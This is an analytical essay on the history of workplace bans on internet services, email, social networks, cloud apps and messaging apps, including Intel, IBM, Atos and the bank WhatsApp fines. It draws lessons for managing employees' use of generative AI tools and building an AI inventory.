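Companies don't seem to have resisted the internet as a whole either. In 1996 the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche surveyed chief information officers at 431 North American companies, and 96% expected to use the internet more over the next two years, Business Standard reported. In a recruitment firm's 1999 survey of more than 4,000 executives, over 80% said managers who used PCs had internet access at work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *More companies watch workers' Web use*.

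Many ordinary staff may still have been offline, since a company can increase its internet use without connecting its clerks. But a clerk whose employer hasn't bought a connection isn't banned from using the internet, so some of the supposed bans may just have been slow adoption that people later remembered as bans.

Some employers banned web access, but most limited who could use which services and for what. Lawrence Journal-World's *Cutting access to the Internet* reported in 2006 that companies were starting to impose bans and to block instant messaging as well. One person it quoted worked for McAfee, whose blocking software was selling briskly.

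### Intel, 1987 to 1993

*Horses and Barn Doors* (Hambridge and Sedayao, 1993) describes how the chipmaker Intel's rules on internet use changed over six years. Hambridge and Sedayao were Intel employees who helped run the company's internet services, and their account includes their own mistakes.

Intel got internet mail in 1987 over a dial-up line. Its computers in Santa Clara, California, dialed Boston several times a day to send and receive messages. Intel had no policy on internet access, but it felt safe because it kept a copy of every message and its modems did not accept incoming calls. But the calls were expensive, and messages could take days to arrive.

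In 1989 Intel switched to a direct connection over a leased line. Staff could now use FTP, which copies files between computers, and telnet, which lets someone log in to a distant machine. Anyone at Intel could use these services to connect out, but the company blocked outsiders from using them to get in. The people running the connection had made this rule without consulting anyone, and it was written down only in a router's settings.

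System administrators across Intel complained that the internet connection was too open and that they couldn't read the policy. Intel then discovered, with what Hambridge and Sedayao call "unsolicited help from federal agents", that intruders had been exploiting the connection.

Intel's second policy partly closed the connection. Only designated machines could connect out, and incoming traffic could reach only certain servers, using certain protocols. Anyone who wanted to run a designated machine had to fill in an application and promise to obey the policy. The site's network managers, the applicant's manager and the information security group all had to sign the application. The forms put off people who weren't serious about managing one of these machines. This time the team had also looked at what other companies did, circulated a draft for comment and obtained formal approval.

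Intel restricted only the riskier services, and any employee could still send internet mail from any networked machine. Many employees didn't know this and asked for accounts on the designated machines just to send mail, so some of the demand for the restricted service was for something Intel already allowed. Once somebody showed them how to send mail from their own machines, they no longer needed the accounts.

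Hambridge and Sedayao remark that "by shutting the door part way, usage boomed", but the boom at Intel is poor evidence that restrictions backfire. They also report that mail in and out of the company had grown exponentially throughout the six years, in line with the internet generally. The restrictions did not cover mail, which would probably have grown about as fast without them. The boom does show that a company can restrict some services without cutting off internet use. Almost every Intel site set up machines for FTP and telnet under the new rules.

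As the number of users grew, Intel also faced security problems caused by its own employees. Some tried to log in to accounts that no longer existed, or used telnet on machines meant for FTP, which could look like an attempted break-in to the company at the other end. Intel's administrators then had to search their logs, find the employee and ask what they had been doing. Most of these incidents were innocent, but they took up a lot of time, and Intel worried that a serious one could force it to cut its internet connection.

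The second policy was written for administrators and contained little for users. Even the administrators received no tools or help, and some of the designated machines turned out to be far more open than Intel wanted.

A task force of security staff, system managers and users then tightened the rules for individuals. Employees needed a business reason for FTP or telnet access. Accounts on the designated machines expired after six months so that forgotten accounts would not stay open to intruders. This was a small nuisance for people who still needed their accounts.

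The task force also produced etiquette guidelines, dated June 1993. Employees were not to type in capitals or advertise Intel products in discussion groups, and they were to read a group for a while before posting. They were also to stop forwarding an appeal for postcards for a dying child in England, who had since recovered. A separate list covered offences punishable by anything from a verbal warning to dismissal, including sending confidential material outside Intel, trying to break into computers and using Intel's equipment for personal gain.

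Every quarter, Intel circulated a report on how much traffic each designated machine exchanged with the internet, how many messages passed through the mail servers and how long they were delayed. The reports helped the team plan capacity and get funding, because managers who had been unsure about paying for the connection usually agreed to once they saw how much their own people used it.

After Intel applied the new policy to some of its main access machines, reported incidents from them fell. Hambridge and Sedayao give no figures, and they admit that gross breaches of etiquette showed many employees hadn't absorbed the guidelines. Taking access away was also difficult. Intel wanted fewer designated machines at each site, but groups that had run their own for years didn't want to give them up. Hambridge and Sedayao found that the best time to change a policy was just after something had gone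 wrong.

As substitutes for direct access, Intel ran an internal server with copies of material from outside archives, and employees with a one-off need could email an administrator, who would search the internet for them. Staff found this less satisfying than searching for themselves. By late 1993 they were demanding to run web browsers on their own PCs. Intel was considering relaxing some of its rules and using proxies, programs that would fetch material from the internet for a PC.

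### IBM's guidelines of 1995

IBM had gone further towards general access by 1995. It had about 35 internet connections, up from four in 1990, and was pushing for every employee to get connected, according to *Internet Usage Guidelines in a Commercial Setting* (Patrick and Trio, 1995). Ordinary users had previously faced hurdles to getting access, and many were now asking what they were allowed to do online.

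The guidelines limited what staff could send rather than whether they could connect. Employees could put "IBM Confidential" material on the internet only if local management made an exception, contracts were in place and the material was encrypted. They could send "Internal Use Only" material unencrypted if IBM had a suitable agreement with the recipient. Employers now use similar rules for the information staff may enter into AI tools.

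IBM was less clear about personal use. Patrick and Trio write that the company decided to allow it because it encourages people to learn about the internet. But under the guidelines, anyone connecting from an IBM address should be doing IBM business. An employee who read only the guidelines would have thought personal browsing was forbidden, even though the people who wrote them thought they had permitted it. This ambiguity would have made it hard to tell from a survey of IBM staff who was breaking the rules.

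IBM let employees review a draft, and Patrick and Trio report high acceptance and far fewer outside complaints about how IBM staff behaved online, again without giving numbers. Complaints are also a better measure of bad manners than of leaks, since an outsider who receives a confidential file by mistake may not complain.

Intel and IBM were technology companies whose staff badly wanted to be online, so other employers may have been slower or stricter. But both companies went from a few connections to widespread use by setting conditions, and neither had to abandon a ban on email.

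### Policies, monitoring and blocking

Rules like Intel's and IBM's became standard in acceptable use policies. In the 1999 survey of executives, 66% said their company had an internet policy, and 31% said it used software to block certain sites. Some companies barred personal use during office hours.

*Acceptable Internet Use Policy* compares policies from the early 2000s, including those of schools and internet providers. One company limited leisure surfing to less than 30 minutes a day unless a supervisor approved more. Almost all the organisations had rules on email abuse, such as harassment and spam, but many left out other problems.

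Employers also began monitoring what staff did. The share of major US companies that monitored employees' email rose from 15% in 1997 to nearly 40% in early 2000, according to American Management Association figures in the same article. *Ever get the feeling you're being watched?* (Amble, 2005) reports that 76% of the 526 US companies in the association's 2005 survey monitored web use and about two-thirds blocked some sites. In the association's 2007 survey of 304 companies, 66% monitored internet connections, 65% blocked sites and 43% monitored email.

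Blocking had evidently become normal by 2005 and stayed that way, but how fast it had spread is less clear. In both its 2005 and 2007 results, the association reported a 27% increase since 2001. That could mean a rise to 65% from 51%, if it meant per cent, or from 38%, if it meant percentage points. The apparent fall in web monitoring after 2005 may only reflect a different, smaller group of companies.

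Employers mostly blocked sites that few employees needed for work. Among those that blocked sites in 2007, 96% were concerned about pornography, 61% about games, half about social networks, and 18% about outside blogs.

Employers had legal reasons to monitor their staff and, in the US, few legal obstacles. Courts were accepting employees' emails as evidence in harassment and discrimination cases. According to Out-Law, the Chambers of Commerce in Britain warned that employers might ban personal email to avoid liability, and news came the next day that Cable & Wireless had dismissed staff for misusing its systems.

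Muhl (2003), in *Workplace e-mail and Internet use*, describes how little protection American employees had. The food company Pillsbury repeatedly assured its staff that their email was confidential and that it wouldn't use intercepted messages to discipline them. It then fired a man over messages he had exchanged with his supervisor. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit, holding that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy on a company system.

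### Whether the rules changed behaviour

In a 2007 American Management Association survey, 30% of employers had fired someone for misusing the internet, and 28% had fired someone for misusing email. Of the employers that had fired someone over internet use, 84% cited offensive content, the most common reason. Breaches of confidentiality were a less common reason, cited by 22% of the employers that had fired someone over email, or about 6% of all respondents.

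These figures show that employers enforced their rules and that some staff broke them, but they don't show how many staff the rules deterred. A company that fired nobody might have had staff who followed the rules, or it might not have checked.

Personal browsing was common, but much of it broke no rule. In a survey by the careers website Vault.com, which Muhl reports, 82% of employers thought it was appropriate for staff to look at some websites unrelated to work, and only 31% monitored or restricted use. More than half had caught someone browsing for pleasure, and 51% thought it hurt productivity, but most tolerated it. High rates of personal use in these years therefore don't show that bans failed, and neither do high rates of shadow AI today.

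A classroom experiment from around the same time gives more direct evidence that monitoring affects behaviour. An instructor recorded what students did on their computers in two sections of an undergraduate programming course, but warned only one section about the recording. In both sections, students could lose marks if he noticed them idly browsing. The warned students spent 43% of their computer time on things unrelated to the course, compared with 51% for the others, and were less satisfied with the course.

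That is a fairly small reduction for students who knew that software was recording everything they did. Employees who could lose their jobs might respond more strongly, but they might also find another connection. *Acceptable Internet Use Policy* lists using outside internet providers at work to avoid detection as a recognised form of abuse, but gives no figure for how common it was. The practice resembles using a chatbot over a phone's data plan, although an employee in 2001 might still have needed the company's phone line to reach an outside provider.

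Having the internet at home may have reduced personal use at work without any rule. InternetNews' *Study* reports that, in one survey, workers with no home access spent 6.5 hours a week on personal business online at work, while those with access spent 3.7 hours. The two groups probably differed in other ways, such as income and type of job. Workers in the survey also spent 5.9 hours a week doing work online at home, and one of the survey's organisers concluded that companies should tolerate some personal use. The headline went further and suggested that limits could backfire. To show that, the researchers would have needed to find that people did less work at home when their employers restricted personal use at the office.

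### Social networks

Social networking is the clearest case of employers banning a popular online service and then changing their minds. In 2009 the recruitment firm Robert Half Technology commissioned interviews with more than 1,400 chief information officers at US companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 54% said their companies banned staff from visiting sites such as Facebook and Twitter at work for any reason, according to IndustryWeek's *Survey* (2009). The share was 58% in a Canadian version of the survey, reported in *A Majority of Companies Prohibit Social Networking on the Job, CIO Survey*.

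Two years later, the American share had fallen to 31%, according to Robert Half Technology's *SOCIAL WORK?* (2011).

| Policy on social networks at work | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited completely | 54% | 31% |
| Permitted for business purposes only | 19% | 51% |
| Permitted for limited personal use | 16% | 14% |
| Permitted for any personal use | 10% | 4% |

The 23-point fall in complete bans between 2009 and 2011 is much too large to be a sampling accident, but over the same period companies became stricter about personal use of sites such as Facebook. The share that barred personal use, through either a complete ban or a business-only rule, rose from 73% to 82%, and the share that allowed any personal use fell from 26% to 18%.

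The survey between these two fits that interpretation. In Robert Half Technology's *TWEET THIS, BUT NOT THAT* (2010), 38% of the technology chiefs had tightened their rules on social networks, while 17% had relaxed them. More of them had tightened rules on personal use than on business use.

Employers seem to have relaxed their bans because they found business uses for the sites. John Reed, Robert Half Technology's executive director, said companies had come to see their value for building a brand, serving customers and gathering information. A marketing department, for example, needs access to Twitter to run the company's account. Reed did not say that bans had failed because staff ignored them, and the surveys didn't measure whether staff had. Some employers may well have noticed that staff were using Facebook on their own phones anyway and decided that a complete ban was no longer worth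 the trouble.

A business-only rule is also harder to enforce than a complete ban. A network block can keep everyone off Twitter, but once employees have access, it can't distinguish replies to customers from personal posts. Many employers evidently accepted weaker enforcement so that staff could use such sites for work.

### Employers that tried to abolish email

Managers banned email to save time and get people talking, whereas most bans on AI are meant to prevent leaks. Most of the email bans also covered only internal email, so even perfect enforcement would not have stopped an employee from sending a contract to the wrong customer.

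One early email ban covered only part of the day. In the 1990s Charles Wang, the chairman of the software company Computer Associates, learned that his managers were getting 200 to 300 emails a day and that people were emailing colleagues in the next cubicle. He banned email from 9:30 to noon and from 1:30 to 4 each day. He told Time that the ban "worked wonderfully" because staff were walking the corridors and talking again.

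In September 2003 the British phone retailer Phones 4u banned internal email. Its owner, John Caudwell, did not use email himself and called it "insidious" (Demetriou, 2003, *Memo to staff*). Staff had to speak in person or by phone, though customers could still write in. The company enforced the ban by blocking messages between employees on its servers, apart from one daily briefing (PLANSPONSOR, *British Firm Cries "Uncle" to E-mail Deluge*).

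Caudwell said the ban would save £1 million a month. According to Reuters' *Company bans staff email!!* (2003), he multiplied three hours a day by the 600 to 700 staff affected and by their average wage. With about 21 working days in a month, his figure implies an average wage of around £24 an hour. If all 2,500 employees had saved three hours a day, the implied wage would be about £6 an hour.

Techdirt's *Workplace Bans Email* (2003) questioned where the three-hour figure came from, and The Register doubted that the ban could cover every internal message. Caudwell called the ban's effect instant and dramatic, but he said this in the week he introduced it. It is unclear how long the ban lasted. Liverpool City Council was more cautious and tried going without internal email only on Wednesdays.

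The largest attempt came from Atos, a French IT services company with more than 70,000 employees. In February 2011 its chief executive, Thierry Breton, said he wanted to eliminate internal email within three years. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that he compared the flood of data to industrial pollution.

Atos discouraged email and also built a replacement for it. It bought the software company blueKiwi and used its product to build an internal social network where staff joined groups for particular projects or subjects. Burkus writes in *Here’s What Happened When a Company Got Rid of Email* that Atos trained 5,000 managers to work without email and 3,500 "ambassadors" to help their colleagues. An Atos insider wrote in *How the Atos internal digital transformation has evolved since 4 years* (2015) that senior leaders had bonus targets tied to their own use of the network and later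 to the health of their groups.

Email at Atos fell, but it's unclear by how much. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Atos claimed a 20% drop in internal email after six months. Burkus writes that overall email had fallen by 60% by the end of 2013, from about 100 messages a week per employee to fewer than 40. The insider's post reports a 70% fall in internal email over three years, and theHRDirector's *Zero email.. can you imagine it?* also gives a figure of 70% per employee.

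These numbers are hard to reconcile. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Atos’s Zero Email Initiative* said in late 2013 that Atos still had work to do before it could show a significant company-wide fall in email. The starting point is also uncertain. Before the programme, Atos counted more than 85,000 messages sent or received by 300 employees in a week, or over 280 each. That is nearly three times the baseline Burkus gives for the 60% fall, though the two counts may cover different kinds of message.

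Posts on the social network can't have replaced all the missing emails one for one. Burkus reports almost 300,000 posts a month, about four per employee, while a fall from 100 emails a week to 40 removes about 260 per employee a month. A single post can replace an email to many people, and staff also had a separate chat program. Some of the emails were probably unnecessary, as Breton had said.

Atos never reached its goal of zero internal email. In May 2014, just after the three-year deadline, its head of human resources said only that the company had "collectively reduced internal emails", according to ITnation's *Atos Zero Email™ Program wins Award for Excellence in Social Collaboration* (2014). By 2015 the company was using email for external contacts and formal communications. INSEAD's *ATOS* (2019), a business school case study, concludes that the company couldn't get rid of email completely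 but did share information more efficiently.

This failed as a ban but probably did quite well at reducing email use, though Atos had a stake in saying so because it owned the replacement software. Burkus also points to the company's higher profit margin in 2013, while conceding that the email programme wasn't responsible for all of the increase. One year's profits at one company are very weak evidence that the programme contributed at all.

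One experiment offers some support for what these managers wanted. *How Some Companies Are Banning Email, Increasing Productivity and Reducing Stress* (Low, 2016) reproduces an article by Burkus, which reports that workers cut off from email spent longer in each program before switching, talked more in person and by phone, and had heart rates that suggested less stress. So restricting a useful tool can benefit even people who would rather keep it. The experiment doesn't show whether a company could keep up such a ban for years.

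### Which limits lasted

Rules about content lasted the longest. Intel barred staff from sending confidential material outside the company in 1993, IBM did much the same in 1995, and employers were still firing people for breaches of confidentiality in 2007. Employers had little reason to drop these rules as the internet became more useful, because bans on leaking secrets or harassing colleagues rarely interfere with people's work.

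Employers also kept blocking websites, at least through 2007. Blocking took little effort and disrupted little work, since the company ran the connection staff used and hardly anyone needed the blocked sites for their jobs.

Employers loosened limits on whole services once staff had a good business use for them. Intel's employees wanted the web on their own PCs, and marketing departments wanted Twitter. A proxy helped Intel give more people access without connecting every PC directly to the internet. Samsung and the US House of Representatives similarly kept their restrictions on AI tools until they had versions they were willing to allow.

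The story about companies giving up on email bans is therefore partly right, because staff wanted more access than their employers first allowed and mostly got it. But employers usually kept conditions on its use, and for social networks they tightened some of those conditions while lifting the ban. There is also little evidence that mass disobedience forced employers to change. The surveys covered employers' rules but seldom measured whether staff followed them, so much disobedience could have gone unrecorded.

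Employers in the 1990s also controlled the internet connection at work, an advantage that was already disappearing by the time of the social-network bans. At Intel in 1990, an employee who wanted to use FTP at work needed a machine that the company had connected. Staff could sign up for cloud software and messaging apps themselves, so these are a harder test of whether an employer's ban can work.

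## Restrictions on cloud software and messaging apps

Before SaaS, a department that wanted new software normally needed the IT department to buy and install it, so an employer could keep a program out by doing neither. SaaS removed both steps because it needed no installation and the monthly fee was small enough to go on a manager's payment card. In *Businesses Underestimate Shadow IT, Cisco Warns* (Roos, 2015), Robert Dimicco of Cisco said that "anyone with a browser and a credit card" could start using an app within minutes, instead of waiting weeks or months for IT.

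To keep an app out, an employer now had to notice it, write a rule against it and enforce the rule, but many employers didn't notice the apps.

### How many cloud services companies used

Dimicco ran a Cisco service that searched customers' network traffic for cloud software. It found that large companies in the US, Canada, Europe and Australia used an average of 730 cloud services in the first half of 2015, while their IT departments had estimated 51. By the end of the year the average was 1,220 and the estimate was 91. Cisco advertised this as "up to 25 times" as many services as IT recognised, but the year-end figures give a ratio of about 13.

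The data came from companies that had engaged Cisco to look for cloud services, and Cisco was selling that search as a service. The Wall Street Journal quoted several sceptics, according to Constellation Research's *Cisco Targets Shadow IT with Cloud Consumption As a Service* (2016). Counting services also gives a site one person tried the same weight as the payroll system. On average, the 1,220 services included 92 for web hosting and 84 for marketing and sales, and Cisco rated only 44 of them, less than 4%, as high-risk.

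The counts also don't show how many services staff were using against the rules. CityMD, a chain of urgent-care clinics around New York, found more than 500 cloud services in use when its IT department officially supported 15 or 20, but IT hadn't necessarily banned any of the others. Cisco says it found shadow IT even at organisations that block internet traffic, but it didn't give a separate count for them, which would have been the most useful figure for judging bans.

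Recent counts vary just as much. The average company manages 305 SaaS applications, according to Zylo, which sells software for managing them. *The 2026 State of SaaS Report* (2026), from BetterCloud, another supplier, says companies use an average of 27 AI-powered applications, or about 22% of their total, which implies a total of about 120.

Staff still often bring software into the workplace by buying it with a payment card. Zylo (2026) reports that spending on SaaS through expense claims rose 267% in a year and that ChatGPT is now the application staff claim for most often. Staff who claim a ChatGPT subscription disclose it to their employer, so the finance department may know more about shadow AI than the IT department does.

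### IBM's ban on Dropbox, 2012

In May 2012 IBM's chief information officer, Jeanette Horan, told MIT Technology Review that the company had barred staff from using Dropbox, which copies a user's files to its own servers and to the user's other devices. IBM also banned Apple's iCloud, smartphone Wi-Fi hotspots and the automatic forwarding of work email to personal accounts, according to Dice's *IBM Dropbox, iCloud Ban Highlights Cloud Security Issues* (2012).

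IBM also kept Apple's voice assistant, Siri, off its networks. Horan worried that "the spoken queries might be stored somewhere", as quoted in *IBM Bans Apple's Siri on Big Blue Networks for Security Reasons* (Taft, 2012). Employers had much the same worry about ChatGPT in 2023.

IBM was extending a programme that let employees use their own phones for work, and 80,000 of them already did. Horan told Channel Daily News that if IBM hadn't supported these phones, staff would have found a way to connect them anyway. This is the usual argument against bans, and IBM accepted it for phones but rejected it for Dropbox.

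The phone programme also gave IBM some means of enforcement, because staff who joined had to let the company manage their phones and wipe them when they left. But IBM had surveyed several hundred employees and found many "blissfully unaware" of which apps could be risky, according to AppleInsider's *IBM bans Apple's Siri from its internal networks for security*. A ban can't do much about people who don't know they are breaking it, so IBM also issued security guidelines.

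IBM offered MyMobileHub, a service it hosted itself, in place of iCloud. Horan also said that some users already had an in-house application with Dropbox-like functions and that IBM was "encouraging people to try it", which suggests that many hadn't yet. IBM could instead have bought Dropbox for Teams, a business version that Dropbox had launched seven months before news of the ban. Fortune's *Personal Tech Gets Down to Business* (2011) describes its employer-managed accounts and single company bill.

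Within a few years IBM was recommending a different approach to its customers. Its *Ushering in an Era of Bring-Your-Own-Cloud-Apps* (2015) urged businesses to embrace outside apps instead of fighting them, and announced a product for doing so. By May 2016 IBM was an official Dropbox partner, and employers could use its management software to control who had access to Dropbox (Clancy, 2016, *Dropbox Strengthens Mobile Support, Gets Closer to IBM*). IBM now keeps some of its internal documents with Dropbox's rival Box, according to Box.

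IBM evidently came to accept outside cloud storage under a contract. But it had products to sell by then, and this change doesn't show that staff had been ignoring the ban. IBM may never have allowed personal Dropbox accounts.

### Why staff go around IT, and whether punishment stops them

IBM's 2015 announcement included a survey of 1,000 employees at large organisations. They said they used outside cloud services for reasons such as better access (45%) and doing their jobs better (37%). IBM also reported that 57% of employees agreed that using these services broke their company's policy but used them anyway.

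The 57% can't be a share of everyone surveyed, because IBM says only 51% of millennials used these services at work, and other employees used them less. If it is a share of users, fewer than 29% of all the employees surveyed were knowingly breaking a rule. That is still a lot of people, but about half as many as the headline figure suggests.

Academic research describes similar motives. Canale and Soulis (2026) summarise it in *Detecting Shadow AI*: departments need tools faster than central IT can provide them, cloud services and personal devices make tools easy to get, and the people who adopt them are rarely malicious. A review of 107 studies concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. Another study followed 27 unapproved systems after they were discovered. Some were phased out or replaced, while others stayed in use, managed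 by IT or by the department that used them.

These findings explain why people adopt shadow IT, but they don't measure how many people the threat of punishment deters. Canale and Soulis also cite a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, but that figure doesn't show how many others the policies deterred. They also cite a model of AI use in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as a baseline policy, though a model's result depends on its assumptions about compliance.

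The threat of punishment should deter employees if they expect to be caught and punished. Neither was very likely with early SaaS. IT departments that thought their companies used 51 cloud services weren't monitoring the other 679, and a company can't easily dismiss half its sales team for breaking a file-sharing rule. Punishment therefore becomes less credible as a forbidden tool spreads, which is a reason to enforce a ban early or not impose one.

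### From blocking apps to managing them

Employers increasingly bought company versions of the services staff had chosen for themselves, so that the employer could close an account when someone left. IBM gives the example of a salesperson who leaves a company without this control and may still be able to open a contact list in an outside app on their own phone.

Central login extends this control to many services. Employees sign in through the employer's own system, which confirms their identity to each outside app. When somebody leaves, the IT department can shut off one identity instead of tracking down 30 passwords. Central login works only for apps the employer has connected, so it doesn't affect a personal Dropbox account in another browser tab. In IBM's survey, one in three employees frequently used both corporate and personal accounts to log in to outside apps.

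Discovery tools such as Cisco's compare the addresses in a company's network traffic with a list of known cloud services. An employer can use the results to block services or to decide which ones to buy. Cisco suggested that IT departments publish a catalogue of approved services for staff to choose from.

It is less clear how many people moved to the approved versions. In IBM's survey, 60% said they would be very or somewhat likely to use cloud apps through a company account if IT provided or approved them. IBM was selling a tool for that purpose, and some of the other 40% may not have wanted cloud apps at all.

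### Banks and WhatsApp

Bans on messaging apps faced a much harder test at American banks, because complying with the law depended on staff obeying the ban. US rules require a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for its customers or itself, to keep all communications relating to its "business as such". That phrase has been in the rule since 1961, and regulators have never defined it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*.

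The rule doesn't forbid WhatsApp, but a bank that can't copy the messages on an employee's personal phone can comply only if nobody uses that phone to discuss business. Banks therefore told staff to keep business off personal apps.

In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities, JPMorgan Chase's broker-dealer, admitted that its employees had often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm kept none of these records, according to *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator. The practice was firm-wide, and employees did not hide it within the firm. Those involved included managing directors and other senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy against it.

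The missing messages affected other SEC investigations. When the SEC demanded documents from J.P. Morgan Securities, the firm often did not search employees' phones, so investigators received some evidence late and some not at all.

JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines*. The SEC then opened investigations at other firms.

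In September 2022 the SEC announced settlements worth $1.1 billion with 15 large broker-dealers and an investment adviser, according to Alston & Bird (2024). The CFTC's fines brought the total for that round to $1.8 billion. American Banker's *SEC's latest WhatsApp probe nets $393M from LPL, RayJay and more* reports that a later round brought in $393 million. In January 2025 the SEC charged 12 more firms. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* (2025) describes these charges as possibly the last wave.

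The SEC's own total since its 2022 fiscal year is 95 actions and $2.3 billion. Compliance Week puts the combined total for the SEC and CFTC at nearly $3.6 billion, so the CFTC probably accounts for most of the difference.

These bans failed badly as a way of meeting a legal duty, because the banks didn't have the records. The cases also suggest that people may ignore a ban even when the reason for it is serious, since these employees worked in a heavily regulated business and had well-paid jobs to lose.

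The cases are weaker evidence about enforced bans, because J.P. Morgan Securities barely enforced its ban. They also do not show what share of messages broke the rule. The CFTC (2021) said JPMorgan had failed to keep thousands of messages in its commodities and swaps businesses, during a period when a large bank would have sent and received billions of messages. The ban may have kept most business on approved channels and still failed the legal test.

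### What the banks and their regulators changed

Firms that reported their own violations paid much smaller penalties. According to Alston & Bird, some that also trained staff and began preserving the messages paid only 10% of what comparable firms paid. This gave banks a reason to look for violations they might otherwise have avoided finding.

Banks also began recording the kinds of message they had tried to keep out. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, reports in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) that firms use between three and more than 50 outside suppliers to capture email, texts, chats and other messages. Employees can then text clients through a channel the firm records. It is unclear how many have stopped using unrecorded channels, because messages on personal phones are still as hard for firms to see as before.

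Recording everything is expensive. Broker-dealers in SIFMA's survey spent between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storage, and 44% of firms had never permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep. SIFMA wants looser rules, its surveys were small and informal, and it isn't always careful with numbers. It says large firms keep over a trillion messages a year, but it also gives a figure of 28 million on a typical weekday, which is about 7 billion a year.

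In April 2026, under new leadership, the SEC criticized its own campaign. It said that the 95 cases had "identified no direct investor harm", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* quotes the SEC as calling such cases "a misallocation of Commission resources".

This doesn't contradict what the SEC said in 2021. A missing message harms nobody directly, but without it an investigator may be unable to find out whether anyone was harmed. Finding no harm is therefore less reassuring than usual when the violation is a failure to keep evidence.

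The SEC also planned to loosen the rules. It put two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Under looser rules, banks would have to capture fewer messages and would have less need to forbid personal apps.

### How far generative AI resembles these cases

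In *The hidden cost of 'Shadow AI'*, Fanning (2025) thinks employers can apply the lessons of shadow IT directly to shadow AI, which she calls "the same challenge with a different coat on". She works for The Access Group, which sells business software.

Workers have similar motives for using chatbots and shared folders without permission. They get the benefit immediately, while the employer bears most of the risk. Signing up takes minutes, but approval can take months. Someone who had studied how staff used Dropbox in 2012 could have predicted that they would start using ChatGPT without asking.

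Chatbots should be easier to replace than messaging apps, though. A banker whose client sends a WhatsApp message has to reply there or persuade the client to switch, and someone who leaves a shared Dropbox folder loses touch with the people still using it. A worker can switch from ChatGPT to Copilot without anyone else switching. An approved chatbot therefore has a better chance of replacing the banned one, as long as it is about as good.

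Business versions of generative AI also arrived faster than those of cloud storage. Dropbox opened to the public in 2008 and launched Dropbox for Teams three years later. Within five months of releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI was promising not to train on business subscribers' data. An employer now has less reason for a long ban than IBM had. But IBM imposed its ban after Dropbox for Teams launched, and JPMorgan's staff waited about eighteen months for the bank's own portal, so employers can be slow even when a business version is available.

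A ban on AI is also harder to enforce. IBM could block Dropbox because it was a separate service with its own address. An AI assistant may come in an update to software that the employer approved years ago, so the IT department has to find the feature and switch it off. Staff who press a new button in a familiar program may not know they are breaking a rule.

A chatbot also changes the work itself, whereas Dropbox returns files unchanged. An employee can put a paragraph from ChatGPT into a report with nothing to mark where it came from, and the history of Dropbox doesn't help in judging the risk of errors that get in this way.

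AI agents differ most from earlier shadow IT. Dropbox stores files, but an agent can use the worker's own access rights to edit them, install programs and write scripts that keep running after the worker has forgotten about them. Canale and Soulis argue that shadow IT could grow exponentially if the tools agents create multiply faster than the employer can remove them, but they report no measured growth rate.

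Agents can also be harder to detect than websites. Some run on a model stored on the laptop and send no traffic to an AI supplier. An employer that relies on the method that worked for SaaS, searching network traffic as Cisco's tool did in 2015, may find chatbots but would miss these agents.

### Which bans people remember

Failed bans make better stories than bans people obeyed, so arguments from history tend to draw on the failures. In the blog post that gave the figure of 1,220 services, Cisco recalled how employees had once brought in their own Wi-Fi equipment and hidden it under desks because their companies were slow to provide any. Cases where staff asked for Wi-Fi and waited are less likely to be retold. Cisco was also selling a remedy, as are many of the people who now compare AI with shadow IT.

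People also remember IBM's ban selectively. Headlines focused on Siri and Dropbox, while the rules on phone hotspots and email forwarding got only a line or two. If staff followed those rules, their compliance would not have made the news.

Hindsight has a similar effect. Bans on cloud services tend to look foolish in retrospect because people remember the services that became standard and forget the ones that went out of business. Cisco reported that 26% of the cloud providers its customers used had a high or very high risk of closing within a year. An employer that kept its files away from one of those providers may have made a good decision that nobody noticed.

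The bank cases are also a biased sample, because regulators publicise charges against firms but not compliance by their staff. They had charged over 100 firms and other entities by March 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Fortune (2014) called refusing personal devices a losing battle for many organisations, "particularly those whose employees aren't handling state secrets or financial results", which implies that some other organisations were able to refuse them.

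The evidence can also be biased toward making bans look successful, since a ban can fail without outsiders finding out. In 2019 an outsider would probably have counted JPMorgan's rule on messaging as a success. Some restrictions that now seem to have held may also have failed unnoticed, especially where the only evidence is that nobody has complained.

A fair test would start with a list of employers that had a ban and check what happened at all of them. The Robert Half surveys of social-network policies come fairly close because they sampled companies regardless of how their bans had turned out, but they didn't check whether staff obeyed. The organisations that told Cisco they had banned generative AI by early 2024 would make a good list for testing AI bans, if somebody went back and asked their staff as well as their security departments.

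## Finding out which AI tools are in use

An employer that wants to ban, approve or replace AI tools first has to know which ones its staff use. Guessing is unlikely to work, since IT departments badly underestimated how many cloud services their companies used. An AI inventory is a maintained record of the AI tools and features in use that lists the owner, purpose and data for each.

### Building the list

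1. Decide what counts. Chatbots obviously do, but the employer also has to decide about AI features in software it already licenses, agents, scripts that staff write themselves, and AI that suppliers use on its behalf.
2. Tell staff about the search, and promise not to punish anyone for tools they disclose by a set date.
3. Collect the names of tools from several sources, because each source misses a lot.
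4. Merge the lists. "Copilot" could mean Microsoft's office assistant or GitHub's coding assistant, and staff may call ChatGPT "GPT" or "OpenAI".
5. Find somebody who will answer for each tool, and ask them to complete its record.
6. Set a date for checking each record again.

Deciding which of these tools to allow is a separate job, and it goes better once the records exist.

The promise in the second step needs limits. An employer can't excuse someone who sold customer data, and if it has a legal duty to report leaks, it can't agree to keep one secret. The promise also has to cover what the employer finds in its own logs. If it uses them to discipline people who answered the survey honestly, it can expect less honest answers next time.

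### Where to look

| Source | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
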